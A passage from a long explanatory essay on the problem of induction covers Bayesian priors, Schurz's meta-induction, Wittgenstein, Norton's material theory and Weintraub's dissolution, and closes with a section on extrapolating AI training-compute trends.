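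Others have tried to narrow the choice of methods by adding requirements to the goal. Kevin Kelly, who works on the mathematics of learning, argued in 2007 that a preference for simple hypotheses is the only policy that reaches the truth as efficiently as possible and with the fewest changes of mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such results depend on which hypotheses and data series one allows at the start.

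The other common complaint is that people live in the short run. As Keynes wrote in 1923, "In the long run we are all dead." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Clark Glymour, replies that induction is the best candidate for short-run success because nothing does better in the long run. That doesn't follow, because a method that does best in the long run can still do worse than others in the short run.

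Reichenbach compared the user of induction to a man who casts his net in an unexplored sea because he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't. Marc Lange pointed out that this assumes the man has nothing to lose by trying. A fisherman who might lose his only net needs to know something about his chances before he casts it.

Reichenbach's proof therefore answers only part of Salmon's question about which rule to choose. The straight rule serves one aim in the very long run, but so do countless other rules.

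### From a sample to the rest

The American philosopher Donald Williams claimed much more for induction in *The Ground of Induction* (1947). He argued that we can show by reasoning alone that inductive conclusions are probable, and David Stove developed the argument in 1986.

They began with a fact familiar to pollsters, that large samples mostly resemble the populations they come from. If a proportion *p* of some very large population has a feature, the share in random samples of 2,500 varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/2,500). This is never more than 0.01, or one percentage point, and about 95 per cent of samples fall within two standard deviations. So whatever the true proportion is, about 95 per cent of samples, or more, lie within two points of it. Applied to bread, the argument runs:

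1. About 95 per cent of all possible samples of 2,500 loaves match the whole population of loaves to within two points.
2. The loaves people have tested are a sample of 2,500.
3. So, with a probability of about 95 per cent, this sample matches the population.
4. Every loaf in the sample nourished.
5. So, with a probability of about 95 per cent, at least 98 per cent of all loaves nourish.

The third step uses what Williams called the proportional syllogism. If 90 per cent of the rabbits in a population are white and Flopsy is one of them, then the probability that Flopsy is white is 90 per cent. Williams regarded this as a principle of logic that covers the cases between "all the rabbits are white" and "none of them is".

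If the argument worked, it would answer BonJour, because it gives a reason to think the conclusion likely and makes no explicit appeal to the uniformity of nature. Critics have attacked it on two points.

The first step counts every possible sample of 2,500 loaves, and most of those samples include loaves that nobody has baked yet. Suppose half of all the loaves that will ever exist are still to be baked. A random sample of 2,500 would then contain about 1,250 future loaves. The chance that it would contain none is one in 2^2500, a decimal with more than 750 zeros after the point. The actual sample contains none, because loaves can't be tested before they are baked. A pollster who wanted to know about people on both sides of a river would have the same problem if all 2,500 people polled lived on the north side.

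Defenders of the argument, including Scott Campbell and James Franklin, reply that we don't need to know that the sample is random, only to have no reason to suspect that it is biased. A pollster who had never heard that opinions differ across the river might reasonably go by the people she had met. This is a fair account of how people reason, but it relies on the assumption that the date of a loaf is irrelevant to whether the loaf nourishes unless someone shows otherwise, and Hume wanted to know what entitles us to assume that.

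Goodman's emeralds make the difficulty plainer. Most large samples of emeralds match the population in their share of green stones, and also in their share of grue ones. Every stone in the gemologist's sample is both green and grue. By the same syllogism, nearly all emeralds are probably green and nearly all are probably grue, which is impossible if most of them will still be unexamined in 2040. Williams could say that the sample is biased with respect to grue, since whether a stone is grue depends partly on when someone examined it. But then he needs a reason to think the sample is unbiased with respect to green, and the proportional syllogism doesn't provide one.

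The move to the last step is also weak, and would be even if the sample were random. Ian Hacking, a Canadian philosopher who wrote on the history of probability, distinguished a rule that is usually right from a claim that is credible on a particular occasion. Suppose that in 999 of a country's 1,000 towns exactly 50 per cent of voters want a new road, and that in the remaining town 53 per cent do. A pollster picks a town at random, asks 2,500 voters and finds exactly 53 per cent in favour. That result is about ninety times less likely in an ordinary town than in the exceptional one, but there are 999 ordinary towns, so the odds are about eleven to one that she is in an ordinary town and has drawn an unusual sample. Her rule that a town lies within two points of its sample is right on about 95 per cent of her visits, but it is probably wrong this time.

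The step from "samples usually match their populations" to "this population probably resembles this sample" depends on which populations one thought likely beforehand. Taking those prior beliefs into account requires Bayes' theorem, which Williams had hoped to do without.

### Where to begin

Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, left an essay on this kind of inference that appeared in 1764, after his death. He may have written it as a direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*. On his approach, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and revises it in the light of evidence by the rule

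P(*h* given *E*) = P(*E* given *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*E*).

If a hypothesis implies the evidence, then P(*E* given *h*) is 1, and Bayes' rule divides the prior by P(*E*). Unless the evidence was already certain, P(*E*) is less than 1, so the hypothesis becomes more probable. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) presents the Bayesian answer to Hume in much this way, as the view that one should believe a hypothesis more strongly the more evidence agrees with it.

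But "all emeralds are grue" implies the gemologist's record just as "all emeralds are green" does, so the rule divides both priors by the same number. If she first thought the green hypothesis ninety-nine times as probable as the grue one, she will still think so after a thousand stones. Her evidence has ruled out many other hypotheses without changing the relative probability of these two.

David Builes makes the same point in *The Ineffability of Induction* with a story about two books. God offers a reader two books, each a complete history of the universe, and says that one is true. They agree on everything up to now, but then one describes a regular future and the other a chaotic one. Everything the reader has observed appears in both books, so no observation favours either. If she thinks the regular book is more probable, she must have thought so before she looked at any evidence.

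Builes then argues that a moderate preference for regularity is not enough. There are infinitely many haywire futures, too many to fit even in an endless list. Someone who prefers the regular future to each of them by only a finite ratio must, by the laws of probability, give the exact regular future a probability of zero. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to believe an exact law of physics. It matters less to a forecaster, who can spread her belief smoothly over all the rates at which an apple might fall and still put 99 per cent of it close to the usual one. But she puts it there because of her prior, so the question of what supports the prior remains.

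An obvious suggestion is to start with an impartial prior, which can be done in more than one way. Laplace treated every possible proportion of nourishing loaves as equally probable. After two nourishing loaves, his rule of succession gives a probability of 3/4 that the third will nourish. One might instead treat every possible *series* of loaves as equally probable. Three loaves can form eight series, and only two of these begin with two nourishing loaves, one with a nourishing third loaf and one with a poisonous one. The probability is therefore 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 after a million nourishing loaves. In the lecture slides *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) notes that this second prior amounts to "maximally dogmatic" confidence that the proportion is one half, which no evidence can change.

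Rudolf Carnap found a whole family of rules between these extremes. For two outcomes, a member of the family gives the probability

(number of favourable cases + *k*) / (total number of cases + 2*k*).

With *k* = 1, this is Laplace's rule, and after ten nourishing loaves the probability that the eleventh will nourish is 11/12. With *k* = 100, it is 110/210, or about 0.52. The two people who respected Strawson's inductive standards but disagreed about how far to trust ten loaves differ in their value of *k*, and the formula doesn't determine which value is right.

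Most Bayesians have given up looking for a prior that reason alone requires. Colin Howson argued that Bayesian reasoning resembles logic, in which people can work out what follows from their premises but must choose the premises themselves. This is useful because anyone who states a prior specifies exactly which form of uniformity she is assuming. But it doesn't answer Hume's question, because that assumption still needs support.

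### Betting on methods instead of events

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher at the University of Düsseldorf, wanted a justification of induction that doesn't depend on any prior. In *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game* (2008), he returned to Reichenbach's idea of a best available option and applied it to methods of prediction instead of events. His meta-inductivist records how well other people's methods have predicted loaves, and bases her own predictions on what those methods predict rather than on the loaves themselves.

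The simplest way to do this is to copy whoever has the best record, but that can go badly wrong. Suppose there are two forecasters, and whichever one she copies is wrong the next day while the other is right. She never makes a correct prediction, even though one of the two is right every day and so at least one of them is right half the time or more.

Schurz's better strategy is to take a weighted average of the methods' predictions. Each method's weight depends on its "attractivity", which is its success rate minus the meta-inductivist's own. A method gets no weight unless it has done better than she has. Suppose her own success rate so far is 0.55, and three methods have rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Their attractivities are 0.25, 0.05 and −0.05, so their weights are 5/6, 1/6 and 0. If the three methods now give 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 as the chance that the next loaf will nourish, she predicts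 0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85.

Schurz took his theorems from a branch of machine learning that studies "regret", the amount by which a learner does worse than the best adviser it could have followed. The main result is that, whatever happens, the meta-inductivist's long-run success rate is at least as high as that of the best method in her pool. In the short run she can fall behind, but with *m* methods and *n* predictions, her success rate is below the best one by at most √(*m*/*n*).

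In the proof, each error is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a success rate is 1 minus the average error. For each method, *R* is her total error so far minus the method's total error. *R* is positive for the methods that are ahead of her, and she weights those methods in proportion to *R*.

1. In each round, *R* changes by some amount *r* between −1 and 1.
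2. Since she predicts a weighted average, her error is no greater than the weighted average of the methods' errors. So *R* × *r*, added up over the methods that are ahead of her, comes to zero or less.
3. The square of *R* + *r* is *R*² + 2*Rr* + *r*². The middle terms together add nothing, and each *r*² is at most 1. So the sum of the squares of the positive *R*s grows by at most *m* per round.
4. After *n* rounds, that sum is at most *mn*, so no single *R* is greater than √(*mn*).
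5. Dividing by *n* gives the difference in average error, which is at most √(*m*/*n*).

With 4 methods and 100 predictions, the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, so if the best method has a success rate of 0.9, hers is at least 0.7. With 5 methods and 10 predictions, the bound is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the same success rate for the best method guarantees her only 0.19. At one forecast a year, those 10 predictions would take a decade. These are worst cases, and she will usually do much better. But she would need 1,600 predictions to reduce the guaranteed gap to 0.05 with 4 methods.

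The proof doesn't depend on what nature is like. The bound holds even if the outcomes are random or a demon chooses them to make her predictions fail. This is the best reply so far to the claim that we have nothing left by which to judge our basic policy for making predictions. We can judge it by how close its performance is guaranteed to come to that of its best rival, which we can work out by mathematics alone. So Salmon's question about the choice of rules makes sense, and it has an answer for one policy.

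The answer shows only that her method is "optimal among accessible methods," meaning that no method whose predictions she can consult will do better than she does in the long run. If a hermit predicts every loaf perfectly and tells nobody, his success doesn't count against her. If every method she can consult does badly, she may do badly too. The theorem compares her success with that of these methods but doesn't establish how often any of them will be right, so it gives BonJour no reason to think that her next prediction is likely to be true.

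A theorem by the computer scientist David Wolpert illustrates this limit. If every possible series of yes-or-no events is equally probable, no method of prediction can be expected to do better than guessing. This applies to meta-induction too, but doesn't refute it, because a method can be optimal even if others do equally well. Schurz argues in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that even the versions of Wolpert's result that seem not to assume equal probabilities do so implicitly, by averaging over all possibilities.

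Goodman's riddle also applies to meta-induction. Suppose one method predicts that emeralds will be green and another that they will be grue. Their records are identical until 2040, so the meta-inductivist has to give them equal weight when one predicts that the first new stone of that year will be green and the other that it will be blue. She will soon learn which to follow, and the bound still holds. But people who expect green emeralds think they have a reason to do so before that stone appears, and meta-induction doesn't give them one.

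There are also as many grue-like methods as there are dates, and the original theorem covers only a fixed, finite pool of methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objected that people keep inventing new methods, so a justification has to cover a growing pool. If somebody adds a new method for every prediction, *m* grows as fast as *n* and the bound in the formula stays at 1, which guarantees nothing. Schurz has since extended the result to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. That answers a good part of the objection, but a forecaster still has to decide at any moment which methods to let in.

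### From the best bet back to bread

So far the argument supports only meta-induction, the policy of favouring prediction methods that have succeeded in the past. Hume asked about induction applied to events, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish because earlier loaves did. Schurz added a second stage to close this gap. He said that inductive methods have so far predicted events much better than oracles, horoscopes and guesswork, so the meta-inductivist favours them. He claimed that this avoids Hume's circle because the first stage has already justified the policy of following past success.

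The argument for meta-induction avoids the crude form of circular reasoning, but its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Sterkenburg, the theorem supports meta-induction, which is a different policy from ordinary induction even when the two agree. If bread began to poison people tomorrow and an oracle had foreseen it, the meta-inductivist would start to give the oracle's predictions more weight, while the ordinary inductivist would keep predicting from the record of past loaves.

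At most, then, she has a reason to predict what ordinary induction predicts on the next occasion. Even that requires induction to have done so much better than its rivals that it takes nearly all the weight in her average. This is probably true of bread, where the rivals have done very badly, but it is much less clear where several respectable methods have short and similar records.

The second stage also relies on people agreeing about the record. The ancient Stoics defended divination by pointing to its successes, and the tribe that trusted the entrails of birds would presumably do the same. Schurz can ask them to write down their predictions in advance and compare the results, and many might change their minds. But nobody can now observe whether a prediction came true a century ago, and historians settle disputes about such events by ordinary induction.

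## Later attempts to dissolve the problem, 1969 to the present

Schurz's meta-inductivist has to trust the record of past predictions before she can compare anyone's success. If she checks the record, she has to trust something else, such as her eyesight or her memory. Some philosophers have concluded that every inquiry relies on assumptions like these, and that people are entitled to rely on them without an argument. Others have looked for a mistake in the way Hume and his successors described induction.

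### Hinges and entitlements

In the last year and a half of his life, Wittgenstein wrote the notes that appeared in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He observed that people can doubt some things only by not doubting others. A historian can check a story about Napoleon against letters and dispatches, but she doesn't check whether every document about him is a forgery, or whether the earth existed in 1800. If she doubted those things too, she would have nothing left to check the story against. Wittgenstein compared the propositions we don't doubt to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn.

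Wittgenstein thought much the same about the uniformity of nature. A pupil who keeps interrupting the lesson to ask whether nature is really uniform will never learn any science, he thought, and the teacher would be right to lose patience. He likened the pupil to someone who looks for something in a drawer, doesn't find it, shuts the drawer, and then opens it again to see whether it is there now. Such a person hasn't learnt how to look for things. Unlike Strawson's 1952 argument, which relied on the meaning of "reasonable", this one concerns what people have to do to investigate anything, and it would hold even in a language without that word.

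People can come to reject a hinge, though. Wittgenstein's notes treat it as beyond serious doubt that nobody has been to the moon, and they were published in 1969, the year Neil Armstrong walked on it. Wittgenstein allowed for such changes, writing that the propositions people hold fixed can shift over time, as a river moves its bed. But which of today's fixed propositions people will still hold fixed in ten years is a question about the unobserved.

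The British philosopher Crispin Wright tried to say when it is legitimate to take a proposition for granted, in an essay of 2004 called "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?" Suppose that some investigation would be pointless if a certain proposition were false. Roughly, Wright held that people are entitled to trust that proposition without evidence if two conditions hold:

1. They have no sufficient reason to think it false.
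2. Anyone who tried to justify it would have to rely on further assumptions that were no more secure.

The uniformity principle looks like a good candidate, at least in a weak form. Nobody has shown that nature is about to become chaotic, so the first condition holds, and if Hume's charge of circularity is right, the second does too.

Salmon had already objected to philosophers who postulate the uniformity of nature, as Russell more or less did in his late work. Salmon argued that if scientists accept their most basic assumption without evidence, science is ultimately a matter of faith. Wright's first condition rules out some faiths, because people have reasons to think that the entrails of birds are poor guides to the weather, but those reasons are inductive. A tribe that trusts the entrails can consult them about whether the failed forecasts matter, and if the answer is no, the tribe meets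 both conditions by its own standards.

Faith may be the wrong word for a habit that, as Hume argued, nobody can give up. But the habit is no evidence that bread will go on nourishing us, and Wright didn't claim it was. An entitlement in his sense permits people to trust a proposition without making it any more likely to be true, so someone who accepts his whole account still lacks the kind of reason BonJour wanted.

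### Facts instead of rules

Hume, Reichenbach and Salmon all assumed that induction follows some general rule, and asked what justifies it. The philosopher of science John Norton (2013) denied in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* that there is any such rule. His "material" theory, first published in 2003, holds that facts about a particular subject warrant the inductive inferences people make about it.

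Norton's best-known example concerns bismuth. A chemist who melts a few samples and finds that each melts at 271 °C can conclude that all bismuth does. If she drew the same sort of conclusion about wax from a few candles, she would be wrong, because beeswax, paraffin wax and carnauba wax melt at different temperatures. The two inferences have the same form, but facts about chemistry support only the first. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. Norton says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, have several solid forms with different melting points. The inference about bismuth therefore carries a small risk and remains inductive.

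This is a sensible answer to Mill's question of why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalisation, while at other times countless instances "go such a very little way". Mill wrote that whoever could explain this had "solved the problem of induction", though he didn't mean Hume's problem. The same answer applies naturally to Goodman's examples. We can generalise from one piece of copper to others because of what metals are like, but no comparable fact connects the birth order of one man in a room with that of the others.

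In a later book, Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, argued that the theory leaves Hume's sceptic with nothing to attack. Someone who defends a general rule either argues in a circle or needs a second rule, then a third, in a regress that the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper set out in 1935. Norton adds that hardly anyone could get far along it. One might defend simple generalisation by appeal to the best explanation, then defend that by appeal to severe testing, and then perhaps turn to Bayes' theorem, but by this point the supply of general rules is nearly exhausted. His own argument is short:

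1. The problem of induction is the problem of justifying universal rules of inductive inference.
2. There are no such rules, because local facts warrant each good inductive inference.
3. So nobody can even state the problem.

Two philosophers had come close to this earlier. Sober argued in 1988 that observations support a hypothesis only against some background theory. When we explain why past sunrises support a sunrise tomorrow, we cite what we know about the motions of the planets, not the uniformity of nature. Sober rejected Hume's argument but kept its sceptical conclusion because he thought the series of background theories had no satisfactory end. In 2001 Samir Okasha argued that Hume's argument works only if people follow fixed inductive rules, which he thought they don't. He then asked whether science could do without induction altogether, a step Norton considers unnecessary.

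### Where the facts come from

The obvious reply is that chemists learnt by induction that elements are uniform. Norton agrees, and adds that other facts warranted that induction and that people learnt those facts by induction too. He thinks this regress is harmless, and illustrates it with the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine.

That claim rests on the conservation of energy. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained the evidence for the law in a popular lecture in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63. He went through one kind of process at a time and showed that whenever one capacity for doing work disappeared, another took its place. He started with clocks driven by weights and mills driven by water, then covered crossbows, gunpowder, steam, melting ice, friction, combustion, fermentation, batteries and electric motors.

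Each item on this list depends on further evidence. For the link between work and heat, Helmholtz could point to James Joule, an English brewer and physicist who used slowly falling weights to turn paddles in a tank of water. In 1850 Joule reported that a weight of 772 pounds falling one foot produces enough heat to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. His figure is within one per cent of the modern one. To get it, he relied on the mechanics of falling bodies, the accuracy of his thermometers, and earlier experimenters' findings about how materials absorb heat. Each of these can be questioned in turn, but each is also a matter of ordinary physics with its own evidence.

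Some of the support is also mutual. Chemists had established by weighing that mass is conserved, and physicists had separately established that energy is. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² combined the two laws into one, so the chemists' weighings now also support the conservation of energy, and experiments like Joule's also support the conservation of mass.

John Worrall and Thomas Kelly, who both replied to Norton in 2010, thought the regress had to end; in Worrall's words, "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". In *Hume, Norton, and Induction without Rules*, Kelly agrees with Norton that philosophers have discussed Hume's problem with very crude models of how people reason. But before anyone had learnt anything by induction, Kelly argues, people knew only what they had observed and what followed from it deductively. To make the first inductive inference, they would have needed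 to know some general fact that could warrant it. They knew no such fact, and on Norton's theory they had no way of learning one.

Norton answers that scientists can provisionally assume a warranting fact and use it to draw conclusions, but they must later find evidence for it. If they never do, they must give up the conclusions. If they do, the assumption becomes one more supported claim. Builders of an arch similarly hold up the first stones with a wooden frame and remove it once the stones support each other. The history of energy conservation doesn't fit the critics' assumption that each warranting fact needs a more general one to support it, since the facts about Joule's thermometers that helped establish the law are not more general than the law itself.

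### Whether entanglement is enough

Norton thinks a circle of support is bad only if it produces a contradiction or leaves open which of several claims is right. General rules that support themselves have the second problem, as Salmon's counter-inductive rule showed. Igor Douven gives another example, the rule of inferring the *worst* explanation of the evidence. A community that used this rule would end up with terrible theories. The worst explanation of that record would be that the rule is reliable, so by its own rule the community should conclude that the rule is reliable. Norton argues that rival theories in a mature science don't stay equally supported for long, because new evidence that favours one of them takes support away from the others.

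This is a good account of why physicists trust the conservation of energy, but Goodman's riddle poses a problem for it. Someone could add to every law of nineteenth-century physics an exception that takes effect in 2040. Joule's weights and Helmholtz's steam engines fit these altered laws as well as they fit the usual ones. The altered laws also support each other just as strongly, because each exception fits the other altered laws. Norton expects further evidence to decide between the two sets of laws, but that evidence won't arrive until 2040, and anyone can then restate the problem with a later date.

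Like any physicist, Norton could reply that no known fact supports the exceptions. A defender of the altered physics will answer that no known fact supports their absence either, beyond the observations that both sides share. Perhaps nobody should take this defender seriously, but the reason can't be that science is entangled, because his version is just as entangled.

Another worry is that the theory still relies on a general rule. The chemist's fact was that samples of an element are *generally* alike. If they were always alike, her conclusion would follow by deduction. Instead, she infers "bismuth is probably uniform" from "elements are generally uniform", which looks very much like Williams's proportional syllogism. That rule seems to work for rabbits and metals alike, but Norton said no rule works for everything.

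Norton might answer that the inference is safe only when nothing marks bismuth as an exception, and that this is one more fact about chemistry. That is true, but "follow the majority unless something marks the case as an exception" is still general advice, and the sceptic can ask what justifies it. William Peden has suggested that Norton openly accept the proportional syllogism, along with the rest of Williams's argument. Norton fears that doing so would create more problems than it solved.

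Norton insists that his theory concerns logic, meaning relations of support between propositions, regardless of what anyone believes. The Israeli philosopher Ruth Weintraub pointed out that bismuth might be an element while chemists had good reason to think it wasn't. The warranting fact would then hold, but their belief that all bismuth melts at 271 °C would be unjustified, however many samples they had melted. Norton accepts this and says the fault lies in their beliefs, not in the inductive logic.

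This defence protects the theory but makes it a weaker answer to Hume. He wanted to know what supports a person's expectation about the next loaf, and a person can only use facts that she has some reason to accept. Norton can tell her which facts would support the expectation if they held, and when she asks for reasons to accept those facts, he can point to more science without ever appealing to a general rule. If she then asks why she should accept all of that science as a guide to tomorrow, he replies that there is nothing further to justify. He compares her to the vitalists, who kept looking for the spark that makes an organism alive after biologists had explained how all its parts worked. Strawson had said something similar about asking whether a legal system as a whole is legal, and she can give both men the same reply, that she is asking whether the system will lead her to true beliefs.

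Norton has dissolved one version of the problem, how to justify a rule that only counts cases, and he may well be right that nobody should have believed in such a rule. His theory is also the most useful of these attempts for making predictions, because it leads forecasters to ask what keeps a pattern going. A forecaster who extends a curve without an answer is in the same position as the person melting candles.

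### Explanation without induction

Popper responded to the regress by denying that scientists use induction. On his account, they guess at a theory, deduce predictions from it, and try to refute it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white" by deduction, so in his view scientists can learn from experience without arguing from observed cases to unobserved ones.

The difficulty comes when somebody has to act. An engineer choosing between two theories of how steel behaves will use the one that has survived its tests. But the test results only describe the past. If she takes them as a reason to expect the next bridge to stand, she is reasoning inductively, and if she doesn't, they give her no guidance. Salmon made this objection in 1981, and Norton thinks it is decisive.

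The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, replies to Hume's problem in his book *The Fabric of Reality*. *Dissolving the Problem of Induction*, a post on the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, presents his reply as a dissolution of the problem. (The 1957 paper with almost the same title is a different work.) Einstein reached relativity by looking for a mathematical structure that would satisfy certain constraints, such as a speed of light that is the same for every observer, rather than by collecting similar observations and extending them. On this view, a theory is more like a compressed description of how the world works than a summary of past events. The same few equations describe a falling bullet and an orbiting satellite, although the two motions look nothing alike.

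Deutsch adds that a theory's predictions can't be separated from its explanations. A theory of gravity could agree with the accepted one except that apples will float from 2040. Its record so far would be the same, but its extra clause explains nothing and raises the new question of what happens in 2040. That gives scientists who want explanations a reason to reject it that doesn't assume the future will be like the past. They would reject a theory on which apples float only in Belgium for the same reason.

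This treats the altered physics better than Norton's theory does, but it depends on preferring theories without unexplained extra clauses. The post acknowledges that its argument relies on Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest theory that fits the facts, and claims as progress that philosophers now have to justify only this principle. Several readers were unimpressed. One said that philosophers had known for about a century that the two problems are basically the same. Another brought up grue and bleen, because which theory is simplest depends on the language used to state it.

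The post mentions one attempt to justify the razor by counting. There are finitely many short hypotheses but infinitely many long ones. The probabilities of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so at most a hundred of them can have a probability of one per cent or more. If we list all the hypotheses in order of length, every one after some point must fall below one per cent, and the same goes for any other threshold. Long hypotheses have to be improbable in that weak sense.

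The counting is correct, but it proves too little to help. The probabilities may not fall away until after the millionth hypothesis in the list. Someone can give the grue hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and the green one 5 per cent without breaking any rule. The argument also works for every ordering of the hypotheses, including one in which "grue" is a short word and "green" needs a long definition.

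Another reader objected that people often have to predict before they can explain. Someone made ill by a berry yesterday should expect it to make him ill today, even if he has no theory of biochemistry. Likewise, when nobody yet understands the cause of an epidemic, people fit a curve to the numbers and extend it, which is induction by anyone's definition. The post's author replied that these people are tacitly relying on a deeper theory, that some cause is producing the numbers and will keep working in the same way, and that scientists have found such stable causes nearly everywhere. The reader answered that scientists have found them to be stable *so far*. The reader was right on this point. Deutsch's account fits Einstein well, but it offers little help to someone who has to predict what comes next from a short series of figures and no theory.

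### Using induction to examine induction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had argued on the same forum in 2008 that people should stop trying to avoid the circle. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he asks why he expects the sun to rise, then asks for the reason behind each answer. He expects the sun to rise because of the laws of physics, and he expects those laws to hold because the simplest theory that fits the facts implies that they will. He trusts simple theories because they have worked, but nothing guarantees that they will work tomorrow.

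At this point, he says, his reasoning does loop back on itself. He predicts that the future will resemble the past "on the simplest and most stable level of organization" he can find, because this has usually worked. He can also see why it would work if the universe is basically simple, and how evolution might have produced a brain that could notice this. Two days later, in *My Kind of Reflection*, he summarized his conclusion that it is acceptable to use induction to estimate whether induction will keep working, and Occam's razor to explain why Occam's razor works.

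Yudkowsky's loop resembles Black's self-supporting argument, but Black supported his rule only with its own track record, while Yudkowsky also includes a theory of the world and of the creatures who reason about it. Either could have turned out not to fit. If physics had implied that brains like ours can't learn from experience, he would have had reason to worry. The check is therefore somewhat informative, though only for someone who already reasons as he does.

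Yudkowsky was open about this. He imagined minds that expect simple theories to be false and frequent events to stop, and that defend these assumptions much as Salmon's counter-inductive man defended his rule. His practical advice was not to be born with such assumptions, and he doubted that this would satisfy philosophers. He agreed that ordinary circular argument is bad and said his loop was different, but admitted that he had not worked out exactly how.

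The LessWrong post describes him as trying to solve the problem and credits Deutsch with dissolving it. It is more accurate to describe him as accepting Hume's point about arguments and rejecting the bridging premise. He therefore has nothing to say to a person who would reason differently, and has only the usual evidence that his own predictions will mostly come true.

### A dissolution that leaves us no better off

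Weintraub's *The Problem of Induction Dissolved; But are we better off?* (2016) rejects earlier dissolutions of Hume's problem, including Norton's, and offers a new one. She concludes that dissolving the problem doesn't improve our position and may even worsen it. Her earlier paper, *Induction and inference to the best explanation* (2012), works out in detail an argument that leads to the same disappointing result.

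She starts with a fault in Hume's description of how people reason. Hume said people always find flame and heat together, and so come to expect heat from flame. But as the philosopher H. H. Price noticed in 1940, hardly anyone's experience is so regular. People see most flames from too far away to feel any heat. They blink as two billiard balls meet and miss the second ball's motion. If people generalised only from what they had always observed together, these gaps would count as exceptions, and they could not conclude that flames are hot.

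Weintraub considers several repairs. Hume allowed that a mixed record produces a "hesitating belief", but people don't hesitate to believe that distant fires are hot. They could rely on what others tell them, though hardly anyone reports the temperature of distant fires. They could also say that someone who stands far from a fire has failed to observe its heat, rather than observed that there was none. This last reply is right, but it needs to be justified.

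Her reason is that the gap has a good explanation. Heat spreads out and weakens with distance, so a flame can be hot without an onlooker feeling it. The rival idea, that the fire itself cools as he walks away, can't explain why someone standing closer still feels warm. By contrast, a woman who only sometimes gets a migraine after eating cheese can't save the claim that cheese always gives her one by supposing that she doesn't feel some of her migraines. A pain that nobody feels isn't a pain, so the days without one are real exceptions. In both cases people decide what counts as an exception by asking what would best explain their experience.

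Weintraub then extends this to cases without gaps. Someone who draws many balls from an urn and finds them all red concludes that every ball in the urn is red, because that would explain the draws, while calling them luck would explain nothing. Weintraub dissolves the problem by arguing that if people reason this way, Hume's argument targets a practice we don't follow, so its conclusion doesn't threaten us even if it is true.

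The trouble is that anyone can rewrite Hume's argument for the practice that *is* ours:

1. The conclusion of an inference to the best explanation doesn't follow deductively from the evidence.
2. Every such inference assumes that nature is explicable.
3. Nobody can show by thought alone that nature is explicable.
4. Anyone who infers it from the success of past explanations is using the same kind of inference again.

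Weintraub allows that this argument may have a flaw, but thinks Hume's original would then have the same flaw, so correcting Hume's description of induction gains us nothing. The rewritten argument also applies to Deutsch, who replaced Hume's repetition with explanation. Norton would deny that it applies to him, since he recognises no general assumption that could serve as its second line. But a sceptic who has read Weintraub could propose "every such inference assumes that the facts now warranting our inferences will go on holding" as that line, and Norton would again reply by pointing to more facts.

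We may even be worse off than before, because inference to the best explanation has problems of its own. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that people can only choose the best of the explanations they have thought of. A detective with three suspects may correctly pick the likeliest of them even though the murderer is a fourth person whom no one has considered.

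## Extrapolating trends in AI compute and capabilities, 2020–2026

People who forecast AI progress from past data are in a similar position to van Fraassen's detective, since they can only choose among the curves they have thought of. The method itself, trend extrapolation, is simple. A forecaster plots a quantity against time, draws a curve close to the points, and reads off where it will be at some later date. Most of the quantities that AI forecasters care about grow by multiplication, so they use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up the axis stand for equal multiples. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals then lies on a straight line, and the forecast is

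value after time *t* = starting value × 2^(*t*/*D*),

where *D* is the doubling time. Nobody disputes the arithmetic. But the forecaster has to decide what to measure, how far back to begin and what shape of curve to draw, and the data often leave these decisions open.

### Training compute and what sustains it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

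In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of the largest models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling about every five or six months. Developers achieved this by buying more and faster chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI also found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and that the electrical power they needed was roughly doubling each year.

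People know what drives this trend, so they have a reason to extend it other than that it has lasted so far. Norton thought every good induction relies on local facts of this sort. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value because, they say, it follows from the economics of hardware.

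The same facts show that the trend can't continue indefinitely. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost multiplies by 2.4 each year, it reaches about $80 billion after five years and $6 trillion after ten, about a fifth of the yearly output of the United States. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints. So someone who knows about the causes can extend the trend to 2030 with some confidence and should expect growth to slow later.

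Individual models can also fall well below the trend line. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI was getting better returns from additional training after the main run. One such model doesn't end an industry-wide trend, but anyone who judged ability by training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

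### What the scaling laws relate

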